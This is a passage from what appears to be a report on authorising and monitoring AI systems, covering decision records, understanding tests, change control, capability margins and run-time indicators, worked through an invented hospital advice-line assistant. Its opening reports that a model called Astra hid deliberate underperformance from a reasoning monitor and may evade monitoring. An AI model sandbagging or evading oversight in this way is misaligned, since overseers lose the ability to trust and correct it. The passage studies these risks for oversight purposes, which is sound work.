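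The most serious doubt OpenAI left unresolved is about monitoring. On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Testers told both models to answer questions badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of the older model's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly. The UK's AI Security Institute also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it did not complete its tests of the model working as an agent.

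This doubt affects both one of the safeguards, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and much of the evidence of good behaviour, which comes from tests in which a model could hide its intentions. OpenAI answers that Astra evaded monitors mainly when told to, and broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. This is somewhat reassuring, but six days after the release the company added a note that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A director who followed the rules for residual doubts would have asked for a limit on the harm before accepting this doubt.

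The staged release was still a reasonable choice, since the most dangerous uses stayed closed to most people. It is much harder to judge whether the remaining risk was low enough, because OpenAI did not publish its target risk level or the full internal report, parts of which could help attackers.

The same episode, the Hugging Face break-in, suggests that the first decision should come before release, because the model responsible did not yet have any customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards. If OpenAI follows through, somebody will have to authorise the training as well as the release.

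### One signature or several vetoes

OpenAI's framework gives one person the final decision. The alternative, which prevents a different kind of failure, is to require several people to agree, so that any of them can stop a release.

When one person signs, that person knows the decision is theirs. If five people must all approve, each can assume that another has read the difficult chapter, and after an accident each can blame the other four. A single authority can also weigh the whole problem. A security manager with a veto has a strong incentive to block a system over a small security risk, even if the delay harms more patients than the risk would, because nobody will blame the security manager for the delay. Vetoes also slow the decision, as separate reviews already do at the US Defense Department.

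One reason to have vetoes is that a single decision-maker can be wrong, ill-informed or under pressure. A chief executive who accepts a risk on behalf of the public may be honest but also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed Astra down at considerable cost. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic maintained its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but each had a large stake in the answer it gave.

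Giving several people a veto can stop more unsafe systems, but it also blocks more safe ones. Suppose a careful director approves an unsafe system 20% of the time and blocks a safe one 10% of the time. If three such directors must all agree, and their mistakes are independent, they approve an unsafe system 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008) and block a safe one 27% of the time.

The gain depends on that independence. If all three read the same file and it omits a software change, they will probably all make the same mistake, and an unsafe system may still get through one time in five. People also check less carefully when they know that others will check. If each of the three therefore passed 60% of unsafe systems, together they would pass about 22%, slightly more than the one careful director. A fourth veto from someone who reads the same summary therefore adds much less protection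 than one from someone with different information or interests.

This suggests different answers for the hospital and a frontier developer. At the hospital, the medical director's bonus does not depend on the assistant, and the reviewer reports directly to the director. One signature is therefore enough for the overall decision, with a few narrow vetoes on questions the director should not weigh. The data protection officer can stop the launch if recording the calls would be unlawful, and the head nurse can stop it if there are too few nurses to run the assistant as the case assumes. Anyone who uses a veto should have to explain within, say, ten working days what would remove it, so that an unexplained veto cannot delay the decision for months.

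At a frontier developer, the executive gains from the release, while people outside the company bear most of the harm. Another internal adviser appointed by the same executive would add little. An outside body that has to agree beforehand would add more, if it has the staff and access to reach its own view. A board that can only reverse a decision has to notice a problem and act, and by then people may have used the model in an attack. If the board has to approve first, its inaction delays the release instead of allowing it. For a model at the Critical level, delay is the safer failure, although it also keeps useful tools from defenders for longer.

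The hospital's director authorises only the first stage, for six months. The head nurse has confirmed that the temporary nurses are in place. If they leave, the assistant stops taking calls.

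## Recording the decision and what the authority understood

The medical director has authorised a first stage, in which the assistant speaks to callers and a nurse then chooses the queue. In three years the director may have left, and a coroner or a successor may want to know why the hospital put an AI system on its advice line. They could not tell from a signature at the end of a long assurance case which evidence persuaded the director, which weaknesses the director knew about, or whether anyone objected.

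### A completed record

A separate decision record can answer those questions in a page or two. This one is for the invented hospital, with an invented name and dates:

| Entry | What the director recorded |
|---|---|
| Decision | Authorise the first stage only |
| Version | Version 3.2 of the assistant, with the components and permissions on list A |
| Use | The assistant speaks first to English-speaking adults who ring about themselves, and suggests a queue. A nurse then speaks to each caller and chooses the queue, and sees the suggestion only afterwards |
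| Criterion | At most 2 of every 1,000 emergency calls end up outside the emergency queue, and at most 100 of every 1,000 other calls end up in it |
| Evidence relied on | The head nurse's rota for the six months, the log of the silent trial (1,500 emergency calls, no misses), the telephone drill and the independent reviewer's report |
| Doubt accepted | Nobody can ring back a caller who withholds their number and whose line drops before they give one. The chance that this happens to an emergency patient during the stage is at most about one in seven. Refusing calls from withheld numbers would turn away about 30 emergency callers |
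| Condition | A nurse speaks to every caller immediately after the assistant does. If the nurses cannot keep this up, the assistant stops taking calls |
| Validity conditions | The components on list A stay the same. About one call in 20 is an emergency, as in the trial |
| Expiry | Six months after the first live call, and in any case on 31 August 2027 |
| Dissent | The head nurse would rather spend the money on permanent nurses and have no assistant |
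| Person answerable | Dr Joan Pettifer, medical director, 11 January 2027 |

The director listed the rota first in the evidence because a nurse will hear every caller, so callers' safety depends more on the rota than on the trial. If the director had listed only the trial, someone who wanted to move to the second stage could argue that the director had already accepted 1,500 calls as enough evidence to let the assistant sort callers alone.

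The condition is something the hospital has to do, whereas a validity condition is a fact that has to stay true, even though the hospital may have no control over it. For example, the vendor could break the validity condition about components by replacing the speech-to-text software. The expiry date has a backstop because the six months start with the first live call, and without it the hospital could launch the assistant two years late based on an old trial.

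Accepted doubts need their own entry because a later reader can't otherwise tell a doubt the director accepted from one nobody noticed. The entry needs the director's reason as much as the doubt itself. If the director accepted a doubt because withheld numbers were too expensive to trace, a successor who finds a cheap way to trace them will know that the reason no longer holds.

Recording the kind of doubt also helps. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* lists doubts about the logic, about the evidence, and about steps that are logically valid but do not fit the real setting. It adds doubts about the outside world, which the developer cannot control. More testing may settle a doubt about evidence, but the hospital must wait until the service is live to count how often callers with withheld numbers are cut off.

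The entry for dissent shows a later reader whether nobody foresaw a problem or somebody raised it and the director overruled them. The hospital would respond differently in each case, since better hazard analysis might have helped only in the first. The head nurse should write or approve the entry, because a director who summarises an objection may weaken it without meaning to.

### The reasons for the decision

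The table contains the decision but not the judgement behind it, which goes in the sentencing statement. In the method that Barrett and colleagues propose, the decision maker uses this statement to justify accepting or rejecting the top claim. For the advice line it might read:

> I accept that the service will stay within its limits during this stage, because a nurse will hear every caller. I do not yet accept that the assistant can sort calls alone, since callers may tell it less than they tell a nurse. This stage should show how often that happens. The head nurse's alternative is safer, but we can pay for extra nurses for only six months. If the assistant fails, we will have spent that money and learned that we need another way to shorten the wait.

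Someone could accept every claim in the assurance case and still disagree with this statement, for instance by showing that the hospital could afford the permanent nurses after all. They could therefore contest the decision without reopening the whole case.

### Whether the person who signed understood the case

A clinical safety officer or a language model could have drafted that statement for the director to sign. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) points out that people are poor judges of their own understanding. Psychologists call one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a complex system in detail until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A reviewer who reads a fluent, finished case may also miss the understanding that comes from arguing over it as it is developed.

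Bloomfield proposes two documents to make understanding visible, and Barrett and colleagues develop them in detail. Experts on the system write the Understanding Basis to argue that the available understanding is enough for the particular decision. The decision-maker writes the Personal Understanding Statement to argue that they have grasped enough of that understanding themselves.

The Understanding Basis starts from the assurance case and adds checks based on the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin. The experts ask whether the parts of the case support one another and whether evidence connects the claims to the real world. A good assurance case already covers most of that. They also look for "felicitous falsehoods", Elgin's term for simplifications that are true enough to be useful, though not literally true. The hospital's assumption that calls are independent is one example, provided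 the author can show that few people call repeatedly.

Finally, the experts compare the case with what people outside the project know, and explain any surprising difference. This was one of the more productive checks when Barrett and colleagues tried it on the fictional robotics firm. They read British government guidance on employees who turn against their employer, and realised that their case had overlooked two dangers. The AI coding agent might influence the firm's staff, or help some other malicious person get into the firm's systems.

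### Four objects and five capabilities

In the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision maker claims to understand four things well enough to decide: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and the choice to ask for this decision rather than another. Barrett and colleagues call these objects of understanding. The fourth is a precondition, because even a perfect understanding of the other three does not help a director who is answering the wrong question.

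For each object, the decision maker has to show five capabilities. The right-hand column gives invented tests for the medical director.

| Capability | What it involves | Test for the director |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace why the main claims follow from the evidence | With the file closed, say why a trial with no misses does not show a miss rate of zero |
| Explain | Retell the argument in plain words | Tell a receptionist what happens to a caller whose line drops |
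| Predict | Say how the case would respond to a change | Say which claims weaken if the vendor changes the speech-to-text software |
| Challenge | Find weaknesses | Find the error that the reviewer planted in a copy of the summary |
| Revise | Say how the case would have to change to support the decision | Propose a smaller authorisation that would be safe with half the extra nurses |

Nobody can do all this for every part of a large case, so Barrett and colleagues let the decision maker rely on other people, provided the decision maker says where. Direct grasp means the director can reconstruct and defend a part of the case unaided. Warranted deference means the director cannot, but knows what that part does in the argument and has good grounds to trust the people who produced it. For example, a statistician's experience is a weak ground for trusting their calculation, and it is much better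 if a reviewer has repeated the calculation from the raw log and got the same answer.

Deference is harder to justify in a large company. A chief executive may rely on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues do not say what the chief executive would have to show to justify trusting the whole chain. This gap is serious because the executives who authorise frontier models are in this position.

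The decision maker also keeps a register of what they do not understand. Each entry needs two judgements: how well the person grasps the item, and whether the decision depends on grasping it. The medical director's register might contain these entries:

| Item | Grasp | Does this decision depend on it? | What the director did |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the language model arrives at a suggestion | Not at all | No, because a nurse chooses the queue | Recorded it, to look at again before the second stage |
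| How the telephone system detects a dropped line | Its role only | Yes | Deferred to the telecoms manager, because the reviewer watched the manager test it |
| Whether nurses would think for themselves after seeing a suggestion | Partially | Yes | Had the system changed, so that nurses see the suggestion only after choosing |

Not understanding the language model is harmless at this stage but could be dangerous in the next, when the assistant sorts some calls alone. The director therefore cannot reuse this decision's register unchanged for the next one. The director should not sign if the decision depends on something that he or she neither understands nor has good reason to take on trust.

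Barrett and colleagues also ask decision makers to record any unease and investigate it. One participant in their trial grew wary because an argument seemed so complete, and suspected that they had felt they understood it before they actually did. The process ends with a verdict on whether the person's understanding is sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient. This verdict is separate from the decision on the system, since a director may refuse a case because they understand it very well.

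### Two trials and an untaken test

For the robotics firm, a team of four spent 12 weeks building the case, the Understanding Basis and parts of a Personal Understanding Statement. The work changed the system, its safeguards and the decision. While writing the statement, team members found gaps in their own understanding of the case, even though they had helped to build it. Someone who only receives the finished file would presumably have more gaps in their understanding.

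They also devised demanding tests. In one, the decision maker predicts the effects of six changes that an expert has kept hidden, and needs at least five answers that are correct or well reasoned. In another, the decision maker explains the system on one page to a production-line worker, who then answers questions about it.

But nobody has taken any of these tests yet, so it is unknown whether they separate people who understand a case from people who have read it recently, whether busy executives would agree to take them, or whether those who pass make better decisions. Each team member dealt with only one of the four objects, whereas a real decision maker would face them all. Some of the tests have people mark their own answers. Barrett and colleagues report that they devised tests for every combination of object and capability, but the test of whether someone can revise the safety argument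 is still blank.

One participant's register shows that someone can fill in a form without making the choices it requires. It lists three things that the decision depended on and the participant did not fully understand, including how well the safeguards would perform. For each, the participant was supposed to resolve the gap, justify trusting someone else, or decline to decide. The entries mostly repeat those three options, and two add that a test would have to provide support. The participant still claimed to understand the argument well enough to continue the investment, but that claim was premature under the method's own rules.

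The second trial used the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would destroy humanity. The decision was whether governments should sign a treaty against building it. The team could sketch an Understanding Basis, though much of the evidence supported theories and analogies because no such system exists. They ran out of time before producing a Personal Understanding Statement. They expect deference to be harder to justify here, since nobody can have a record of competence with an unbuilt system.

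Both trials therefore show that people can fill in much of the paperwork and learn from doing so, at least when the method's inventor is there to help. This is enough to justify the quick parts, since the medical director could complete the register and take the five tests in the table in an afternoon. It would be too early for a regulator to treat a pass on these tests as proof of understanding.

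### Records in use

Official and corporate records cover some of these entries well and omit others. In the US government, NIST's guidance on authorising computer systems calls for a short document containing the decision, its terms and conditions, an end date or renewal schedule, and any events that should trigger a review. The evidence is in an accompanying package of plans and assessment reports. This format covers limits well but doesn't include dissent or the official's own understanding.

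A company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sends a model report to the European Commission's AI Office. In it, the company has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer hold, and how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders had any input. The foreseeable conditions are close to a list of validity conditions, which many records lack.

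Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its public models, and some internal ones, every three to six months. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, each report has to describe the threats considered, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The company must also report where its safeguards departed from the previous report's description, and whether decisions to use models internally between reports still look reasonable. The hospital should likewise open its next decision record with what changed since the last one and which of the director's expectations proved wrong.

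The reports are less informative about dissent because the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the internal criticism its executives see. Outsiders may never learn whether an employee who knew the evidence disagreed with the conclusion.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Anthropic may remove material from the public version for reasons that include complying with the law, protecting its intellectual property, keeping dangerous information from attackers and protecting people's privacy. Since the February version of the policy, it has added a promise to disclose that each redaction exists and an aim to give a brief reason. However, in February it promised its regular-clearance staff the final report without redactions, while in the July version it commits only to aim for as few redactions as possible in their copy. A large number of employees will still receive the full text.

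Anthropic must also obtain an outside review if a report covers a model above the company's threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so the rule will probably apply to its next heavily redacted report. The company's executives, its board or the trust can each decide that a report is that heavily redacted. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review of any report, and it must approve the choice of reviewer, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

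The reviewer has to say whether any redaction bears on a point where they disagree with the company. This is the most useful of the rules, because a redaction matters much more to a reader when it affects a disputed point. The rule does not let the reader settle the dispute, as METR's work on redacted evidence has shown.

The case for publishing the reasons for a decision is strongest where the people at risk had no part in it. Once the reasons are published, those people can find mistakes that insiders missed, and the company cannot quietly replace its reasons after an accident. Secrecy also has benefits. A description of how to get past a safeguard helps attackers, and employees may be less candid if they expect their objections to be made public.

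The author can avoid much of this conflict by treating the evidence and the decision separately. Test results may contain instructions for an attack, but a criterion, an expiry date or a list of conditions rarely does. OpenAI did not publish its target risk level for Astra, though that figure would probably not have helped a hacker. Commercial secrecy is the weakest reason for withholding anything that affects the size of the risk, because it protects the company rather than the people exposed to the harm.

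The author should also write one full record and produce the public version by marking and removing passages. Accounts written separately can differ, as when Anthropic gave the public a vaguer figure for its research speed than the one in its private report.

The invented hospital could publish its whole record except list A, which would show attackers which software versions to target. The published record should include the doubt about withheld numbers, because callers who know that the hospital cannot ring back a withheld number can choose to show theirs before they dial.

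## Deciding which changes reopen an authorisation

The medical director authorised version 3.2 of the assistant for as long as the components on list A stay the same, but software seldom goes six months without changing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against presuming that evidence for one configuration is still valid after a material change. However, correcting a spelling mistake doesn't justify repeating a long trial. The hospital needs a way to tell which changes matter and how much work must be repeated after each one.

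Some of them do not involve the software at all:

| What changes | Invented example | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The company behind the language model retrains it | That company, and the vendor if someone tells it |
| Prompts | The vendor rewrites its standing instructions to the model | The vendor |
| Tools | The assistant can now look up a caller's appointments | The vendor and the hospital |
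| Safeguards | The security manager makes the filter stricter | The hospital's IT staff |
| Data | The head nurse adds a symptom to the emergency list | The nurses |
| Users | Patients from a second town start to use the line | The hospital's managers |
| Setting | The nearest emergency department closes at night | Everyone, though few would connect it with the assistant |

The clinical safety officer, who keeps the case up to date, may be the last to hear about any of these changes. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked how device makers could detect updates to a model that another company supplies. The law firm alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Covington, 2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers.

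The hospital could use both. Its contract could require the vendor to announce every update. Each morning, a program could play the assistant the same 200 calls, acted out by nurses, and compare its answers with the previous day's. A few answers may differ by chance, but a sudden jump in the number that differ suggests that somebody changed something. Announcements alone are not enough, since the officer misjudged the one about the speech-to-text software during the silent trial.

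### Tracing a change through the case

Impact analysis works out which parts of a case a change affects. Suppose the head nurse adds "sudden loss of vision" to the list of emergency symptoms, and that the hospital has installed the simple program that searches transcripts for listed symptoms. The analysis has five steps:

1. The author finds everything in the case that mentions or depends on the list. This includes the claim that calls with a listed symptom go into the emergency queue, the panel's verdicts on the trial calls, and the search program.
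2. The author follows the argument upward from each of these items, and marks every claim on the way to the top as unsupported until someone has checked it.
3. For each marked item, the author decides whether it still holds, needs a fresh check or is void, and writes down why. The panel judged the trial calls by the old list. If a caller with sudden loss of vision went into the same-day queue, the panel may have counted that as correct, but by the new list it is a missed emergency.
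4. The author looks for new ways to cause harm that no existing claim mentions. If the program searches for "can't see", it will also catch people who can't see a doctor until Thursday.
5. The author works out the figures again and compares them with the acceptance criterion.

This change could break both halves of the top claim. One missed emergency among the 1,500 trial calls would push the upper bound on the miss rate over the limit. The hospital has deleted the recordings, so the panel can check for such calls only if its notes include each caller's symptoms. The service was already expected to send about 98 of every 1,000 non-emergency calls to the emergency queue, and the limit is 100. If the new search phrase adds another 5, the total of 103 would exceed that limit. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)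 reports that the FDA is also concerned that tools that escalate care can be unsafe if they escalate too few or too many patients.

During the first stage, nurses would correct these mistakes. The hospital would need a narrower search phrase before it let the assistant sort calls alone.

Following the argument upward reveals only the connections that somebody recorded. Gohar and colleagues point out that one defeater can affect several parts of a case and lead to others elsewhere, so they suggest starting with the part under direct attack and widening the search in rounds. Their defeater cards also have fields for the version in which someone found the defeater and the events that should reopen it. For example, the card for withheld numbers could name a change of telephone supplier. They recommend trying the cards first where one team builds a system and another maintains it, since the maintainers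 were not there when the builders settled each doubt.

### How much of this software can do

A program can do part of the tracing. If every item of evidence is linked to the component versions it came from, the program can compare those versions each night with the ones in use and flag any mismatch. This check would have caught the speech-to-text update on the first day.

Tools for continuous assurance monitor a running system and trigger an update to its assurance case. According to Gohar and colleagues, someone has to specify the triggers beforehand, and the tools do not handle changes of context. The researchers suggest that automated tools, including ones built on language models, could help people find less obvious paths through an argument, but they did not test how many such paths the tools find or miss.

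The hospital could run a small test of a tool on its own past changes. For each one, it would give the tool the case as it stood before the change, describe the change, and compare the tool's list of affected claims with the list that people eventually drew up. The speech-to-text update should be easy. The new symptom is harder, because the tool has to identify that the panel's verdicts depended on the old list of symptoms. A tool is unlikely to detect the closure of a nearby emergency department unless someone reports it, although the closure could bring the line many more urgent calls. The test should also include harmless changes, because a tool that flags half the case every time doesn't save any work.

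A tool can safely mark a claim as unsupported, because a mistake takes someone an hour to check. But even with a good tool, a person should decide whether to restore support. If the tool restored it whenever a test passed, the case could look complete although nobody had considered whether that was still the right test.

### When the authority must sign again

The director can't review every change, and trying to would leave less time for the important ones. US law on medical devices provides a useful threshold. A maker that has shown its device is equivalent to an existing one must make a new submission for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change in the device's intended use. The threshold is lower for devices that need full approval, which are generally the riskiest. For these, any change that affects safety or effectiveness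 normally meets the threshold.

The word "could" makes the maker decide whether a change is significant before it has test results. Otherwise the maker might test the new version, find nothing wrong, and conclude that the change was never significant.

The hospital can base its own threshold on the decision record:

- If a change affects no claim, such as a new typeface on the nurses' screens, the officer logs it.
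- If it affects some claims but fresh checks support them again, the officer updates the case and informs the director.
- If it contradicts an entry in the decision record, voids evidence that the director relied on, or leaves a new doubt that nobody can remove, the director has to sign again.

The officer should not sort changes into these groups alone, because the last group creates the most work for the officer. A second person, such as the head nurse, could confirm each choice, and the independent reviewer could check a sample. Kapusta and colleagues also want a standard set of information with every change request and a way to verify that each site is running the approved configuration.

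The author should compare each new version with the one the director signed for, because small changes can add up to a large one unnoticed if the baseline moves with each version. The FDA has a similar rule for makers who prove that a new device is equivalent to an older one. If the older device's maker has changed it under a plan that the FDA authorised in advance, the comparison must use the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission.

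### Changes authorised in advance

In a predetermined change control plan, a maker describes future changes to a device when it first applies to sell it. The FDA reviews the changes together with the device, and the maker can then carry them out without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The examples are for the invented advice line.

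| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, its expected effect on performance and how often it will happen | The vendor may update the speech-to-text software twice in six months, to handle accents and background noise better |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed pass marks, and release the update and tell users | On 2,000 recordings, the new software must catch every listed symptom that the software on list A catches. Nurses hear about the update a week beforehand |
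| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and how the tests control the risks | The new software might mishear a symptom, which the model and the search program would then both miss |

The plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data of the same kind or accepting images from another brand of scanner. It will consider changes that the software implements automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

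If an update fails its pass mark, the plan does not cover it. A maker who sells the updated device anyway is generally breaking the law, and the FDA can seize the product. The hospital should be equally strict, because the pass mark would mean very little if the vendor could keep adjusting an update and retesting it on the same recordings until it passed.

These plans save time because the FDA does not intend to review a change again if the maker carried it out as agreed. But whoever signs a plan accepts changes they will never see, based on a test designed before those changes existed. The hospital's plan should therefore allow a fixed number of updates and expire with the authorisation.

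The plans started as an experiment, and Covington dates the first ones to 2020. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over them in December 2022, and the agency reissued its final guidance in August 2025. The new edition explains when a change still needs a fresh submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Britain's regulator held a workshop on the plans in February 2026 (MHRA, *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum finished a document on such plans for software in August 2026. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes it in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* as listing principles for regulators and elements for makers to include.

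Nobody knows yet how well the plans would work for a system like the advice-line assistant. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA's August paper mentions change control plans as one option for such devices. But the web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is for discussion only and is not even draft guidance. The paper has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and Covington thinks a formal policy could be months or years away.

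A new language model would fit badly into one of these plans because the hospital cannot describe in advance how a model that does not exist yet will differ from the present one. The hospital could write a protocol that repeats every test involving the model, but that would save only the director's signature, which is the part of the process that takes the least work.

### A new model under the assistant

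Suppose the first live call came on 1 February 2027. In April the vendor announces that the company behind the language model will withdraw it at the end of June, and that version 4.0 of the assistant will use a newer model. The officer goes through the evidence:

| Evidence | After the replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The nurses' rota | Still valid | It has nothing to do with the model |
| The nurses' own miss rate, which set the limit | Still valid | It describes the service before the assistant |
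| The drill in which engineers switched the assistant off | Still valid | It tested the telephone system |
| The check that the telephone system accepts only the name of a queue | Still valid, but needs a joint test | The new model may answer "Emergency queue" where the old one answered "emergency" |
| The share of emergency callers the filter blocks | Still valid | The filter reads the transcript before the model does |
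| What callers tell a machine and then a nurse | Probably still valid | It is about callers, provided that the assistant asks the same questions |
| The vendor's test on 20,000 emergency recordings | Void, but quick to repeat | The vendor still has the recordings |
| The silent trial of 1,500 emergency calls | Void, and slow to repeat | The hospital has deleted the recordings |

The joint test matters because a trivial difference in wording could make the telephone system reject every answer. The system would then treat every call as unsorted and, once the assistant was working alone, put every caller in the emergency queue.

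Repeating the vendor's test is less informative if the vendor used the same recordings to adjust version 4.0. In its guidance, the FDA asks for test data that are independent of the data used to train and tune a model, and generally from different sites. The vendor should therefore set aside some recordings that nobody uses during development.

The replacement breaks the validity condition about list A, so from the end of June the hospital has to get a new signature or stop using the assistant. Signing for the first stage is easy once the joint test has passed, because a nurse still chooses every queue.

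The second stage, in which the assistant sorts some calls by itself, is now further away. By the end of June the old model will have suggested a queue for about 1,250 emergency callers, but those suggestions aren't evidence of what the new model would have done. If the vendor runs the new model in the background from 1 May, it will have sorted about 750 emergency calls by 1 August, when the first stage ends. Even with no misses in those calls, the true miss rate could be as high as 4 in 1,000, twice the limit. Showing that the rate is within the limit would take about 1,500 calls with no misses, which would mean waiting until November and require three more months of temporary nurses.

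A supplier's timetable is a poor reason for the director to accept the shorter test, because the hospital had already chosen the longer one as its standard. If the experts were again 80% sure beforehand that the assistant misses no more than 1 in 1,000, then 750 calls without a miss would make them about 89% sure that it is within the limit, compared with 95% after 1,500. To prevent this problem, the contract should have required the vendor to give at least six months' notice, which is how long the hospital's slowest test takes, and to keep both models running during that time.

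Modules save work when a change affects only one of them, as when the telephone supplier replaces a switch, but a new language model affects several. The head nurse has to redo the sorting module, including the separate results for callers with slurred speech, and the telecoms manager has to repeat the joint test. The security manager also has to find out how the new model responds to the 5 in every 100 tricks that get past the filter.

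Withdrawing the model would do more damage if the filter's supplier had built its product on the same model, because the evidence for both the assistant and the safeguard around it would then be void. The hospital might also use the model to draft discharge letters, under a different case with a different owner. Each owner should therefore mark every item of evidence that depends on the model, so that the hospital can see in advance how much evidence a withdrawal would void.

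Better information from the model's developer would reduce the work. The FDA is considering voluntary master files, which would let a developer give the agency confidential details of a model that device makers could refer to in their own applications. Such a file might show what had changed between two versions, but it would not replace the hospital's tests. Covington notes that the FDA still expects the device maker to evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it.

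### Expiry dates and capability margins

A case can also go out of date without an announced change. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that US quality rules require makers to verify a released device again after a design change, but the performance of generative AI may drift even when the design stays the same. The hospital therefore needs regular reassessments, and Kapusta and colleagues also want a reassessment whenever someone identifies a risk the team may not have anticipated.

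The hospital can choose the interval by estimating how long each item of evidence is likely to stay valid. None of the trial's calls came from January or February, when chest infections are common. The test of the filter used a standard set of tricks, and people will invent new ones. The author can give each item a date after which nobody may rely on it without a fresh check. The authorisation should expire no later than the earliest date among the items it relies on.

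Some cases for frontier models depend on a capability margin, the gap between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. Suppose a developer argues that its models are safe because the longest tasks they can complete are a quarter as long as the tasks an attacker would need help with. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software task that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months. The margin then lasts for:

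> doubling time × log₂(margin) = 3.6 × log₂(4) = 3.6 × 2 = 7.2 months

A margin of 2 would last 3.6 months, and a margin of 10 about a year. DeepMind expected its case about scheming to cover its model's immediate successors for four months. If the relevant abilities grew at METR's rate, they would increase by a factor of about 2.2 in that time, so the case would need to start with at least that much margin.

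This growth occurs across successive models, so an unchanged model does not follow the trend, although people may get more out of it with better tools and instructions. The calculation matters for a case that is also meant to cover a developer's next models, or for safeguards that must withstand attackers with access to the latest models.

The result is also very rough. METR's figure is for software tasks, and skill at deception or biology may grow at a different rate. Even the rate for software is uncertain. METR put the task length at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks. Those two figures imply a doubling every 4.2 months, which would make the margin last 8.4 months. Progress also comes in jumps, so a single release could use up the whole margin at once. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time may also be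 a poor guide to the danger, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success in twenty.

A developer should therefore review the authorisation well before 7.2 months have passed. It could set the authorisation to expire after 3.6 months, when half the doublings have occurred, and measure every new model before applying the old case to it.

If the hospital's director has not signed again by the expiry date, the assistant should stop taking calls and the nurses should go back to answering them alone.

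## Monitoring the system in use and withdrawing authorisation

A log of changes and an expiry date protect the hospital from events that somebody announces or schedules. Unplanned events could also occur in the invented assistant's first spring. A new virus with early symptoms like those of a cold might spread, so that emergency callers describe their symptoms in words that were rare in the assistant's tests. The telephone system might miss a dropped call, despite the claim in the assurance case that it catches them all. Someone might post a new way to trick language models, or researchers might find that the speech-to-text software mishears older people.

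Staff can cause drift too. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe "practical drift", in which people relax one safeguard after another for good reasons, and nobody notices that the safety margin has shrunk because nothing goes wrong. Denney and Pai compare this to driving with traffic that exceeds the speed limit. On busy evenings, for example, the hospital's nurses might let callers wait ten minutes after the assistant has finished with them, although the director's decision requires a nurse to speak to them immediately.

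### From validity condition to indicator

The hospital has to check whether the conditions listed in the decision record still hold. For each condition, it needs a measurable indicator, a threshold, an owner and a response. It should agree on all of these before the first live call, as it did with the acceptance criterion.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, derive indicators from the safety case by asking what could happen in operation to defeat each element. In their self-driving car example, one claim is that the software detects pedestrians as well as required. The people responsible for the fleet count missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles and investigate if the rate exceeds the testing rate by more than 10%. The car did better in testing than it had to, so this trigger leaves time to act before the car breaks its safety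 requirement. Other triggers, such as an unapproved software version or a camera that nobody has calibrated for six months, need no statistics.

For the advice line, the list might begin like this:

| What must stay true | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The components on list A are the same | Nightly comparison of versions | Any mismatch | Telecoms manager | Switch the assistant off until the clinical safety officer has traced the change |
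| About one call in 20 is an emergency | Emergency calls per month | Fewer than 200 or more than 300 | Head nurse | Find the cause within a week and work out the case's figures again |
| A nurse speaks to every caller immediately | Wait between the assistant and the nurse | More than one minute for any caller | Head nurse | Send no more calls to the assistant until the nurses catch up |
| The filter stops 95 of 100 tricks | Monthly test that includes newly published tricks | More than 5 in 100 get through | Security manager | Adjust the filter, then check again how many emergency callers it blocks |
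| No new finding contradicts the case | Monthly search of research and suppliers' notices | Any relevant finding | Clinical safety officer | Enter it as a defeater and start investigating within five days |

The line is expected to receive about 250 emergency calls a month, and chance typically moves that number by about 15. A monthly total below 200 or above 300 would almost certainly have a cause other than chance.

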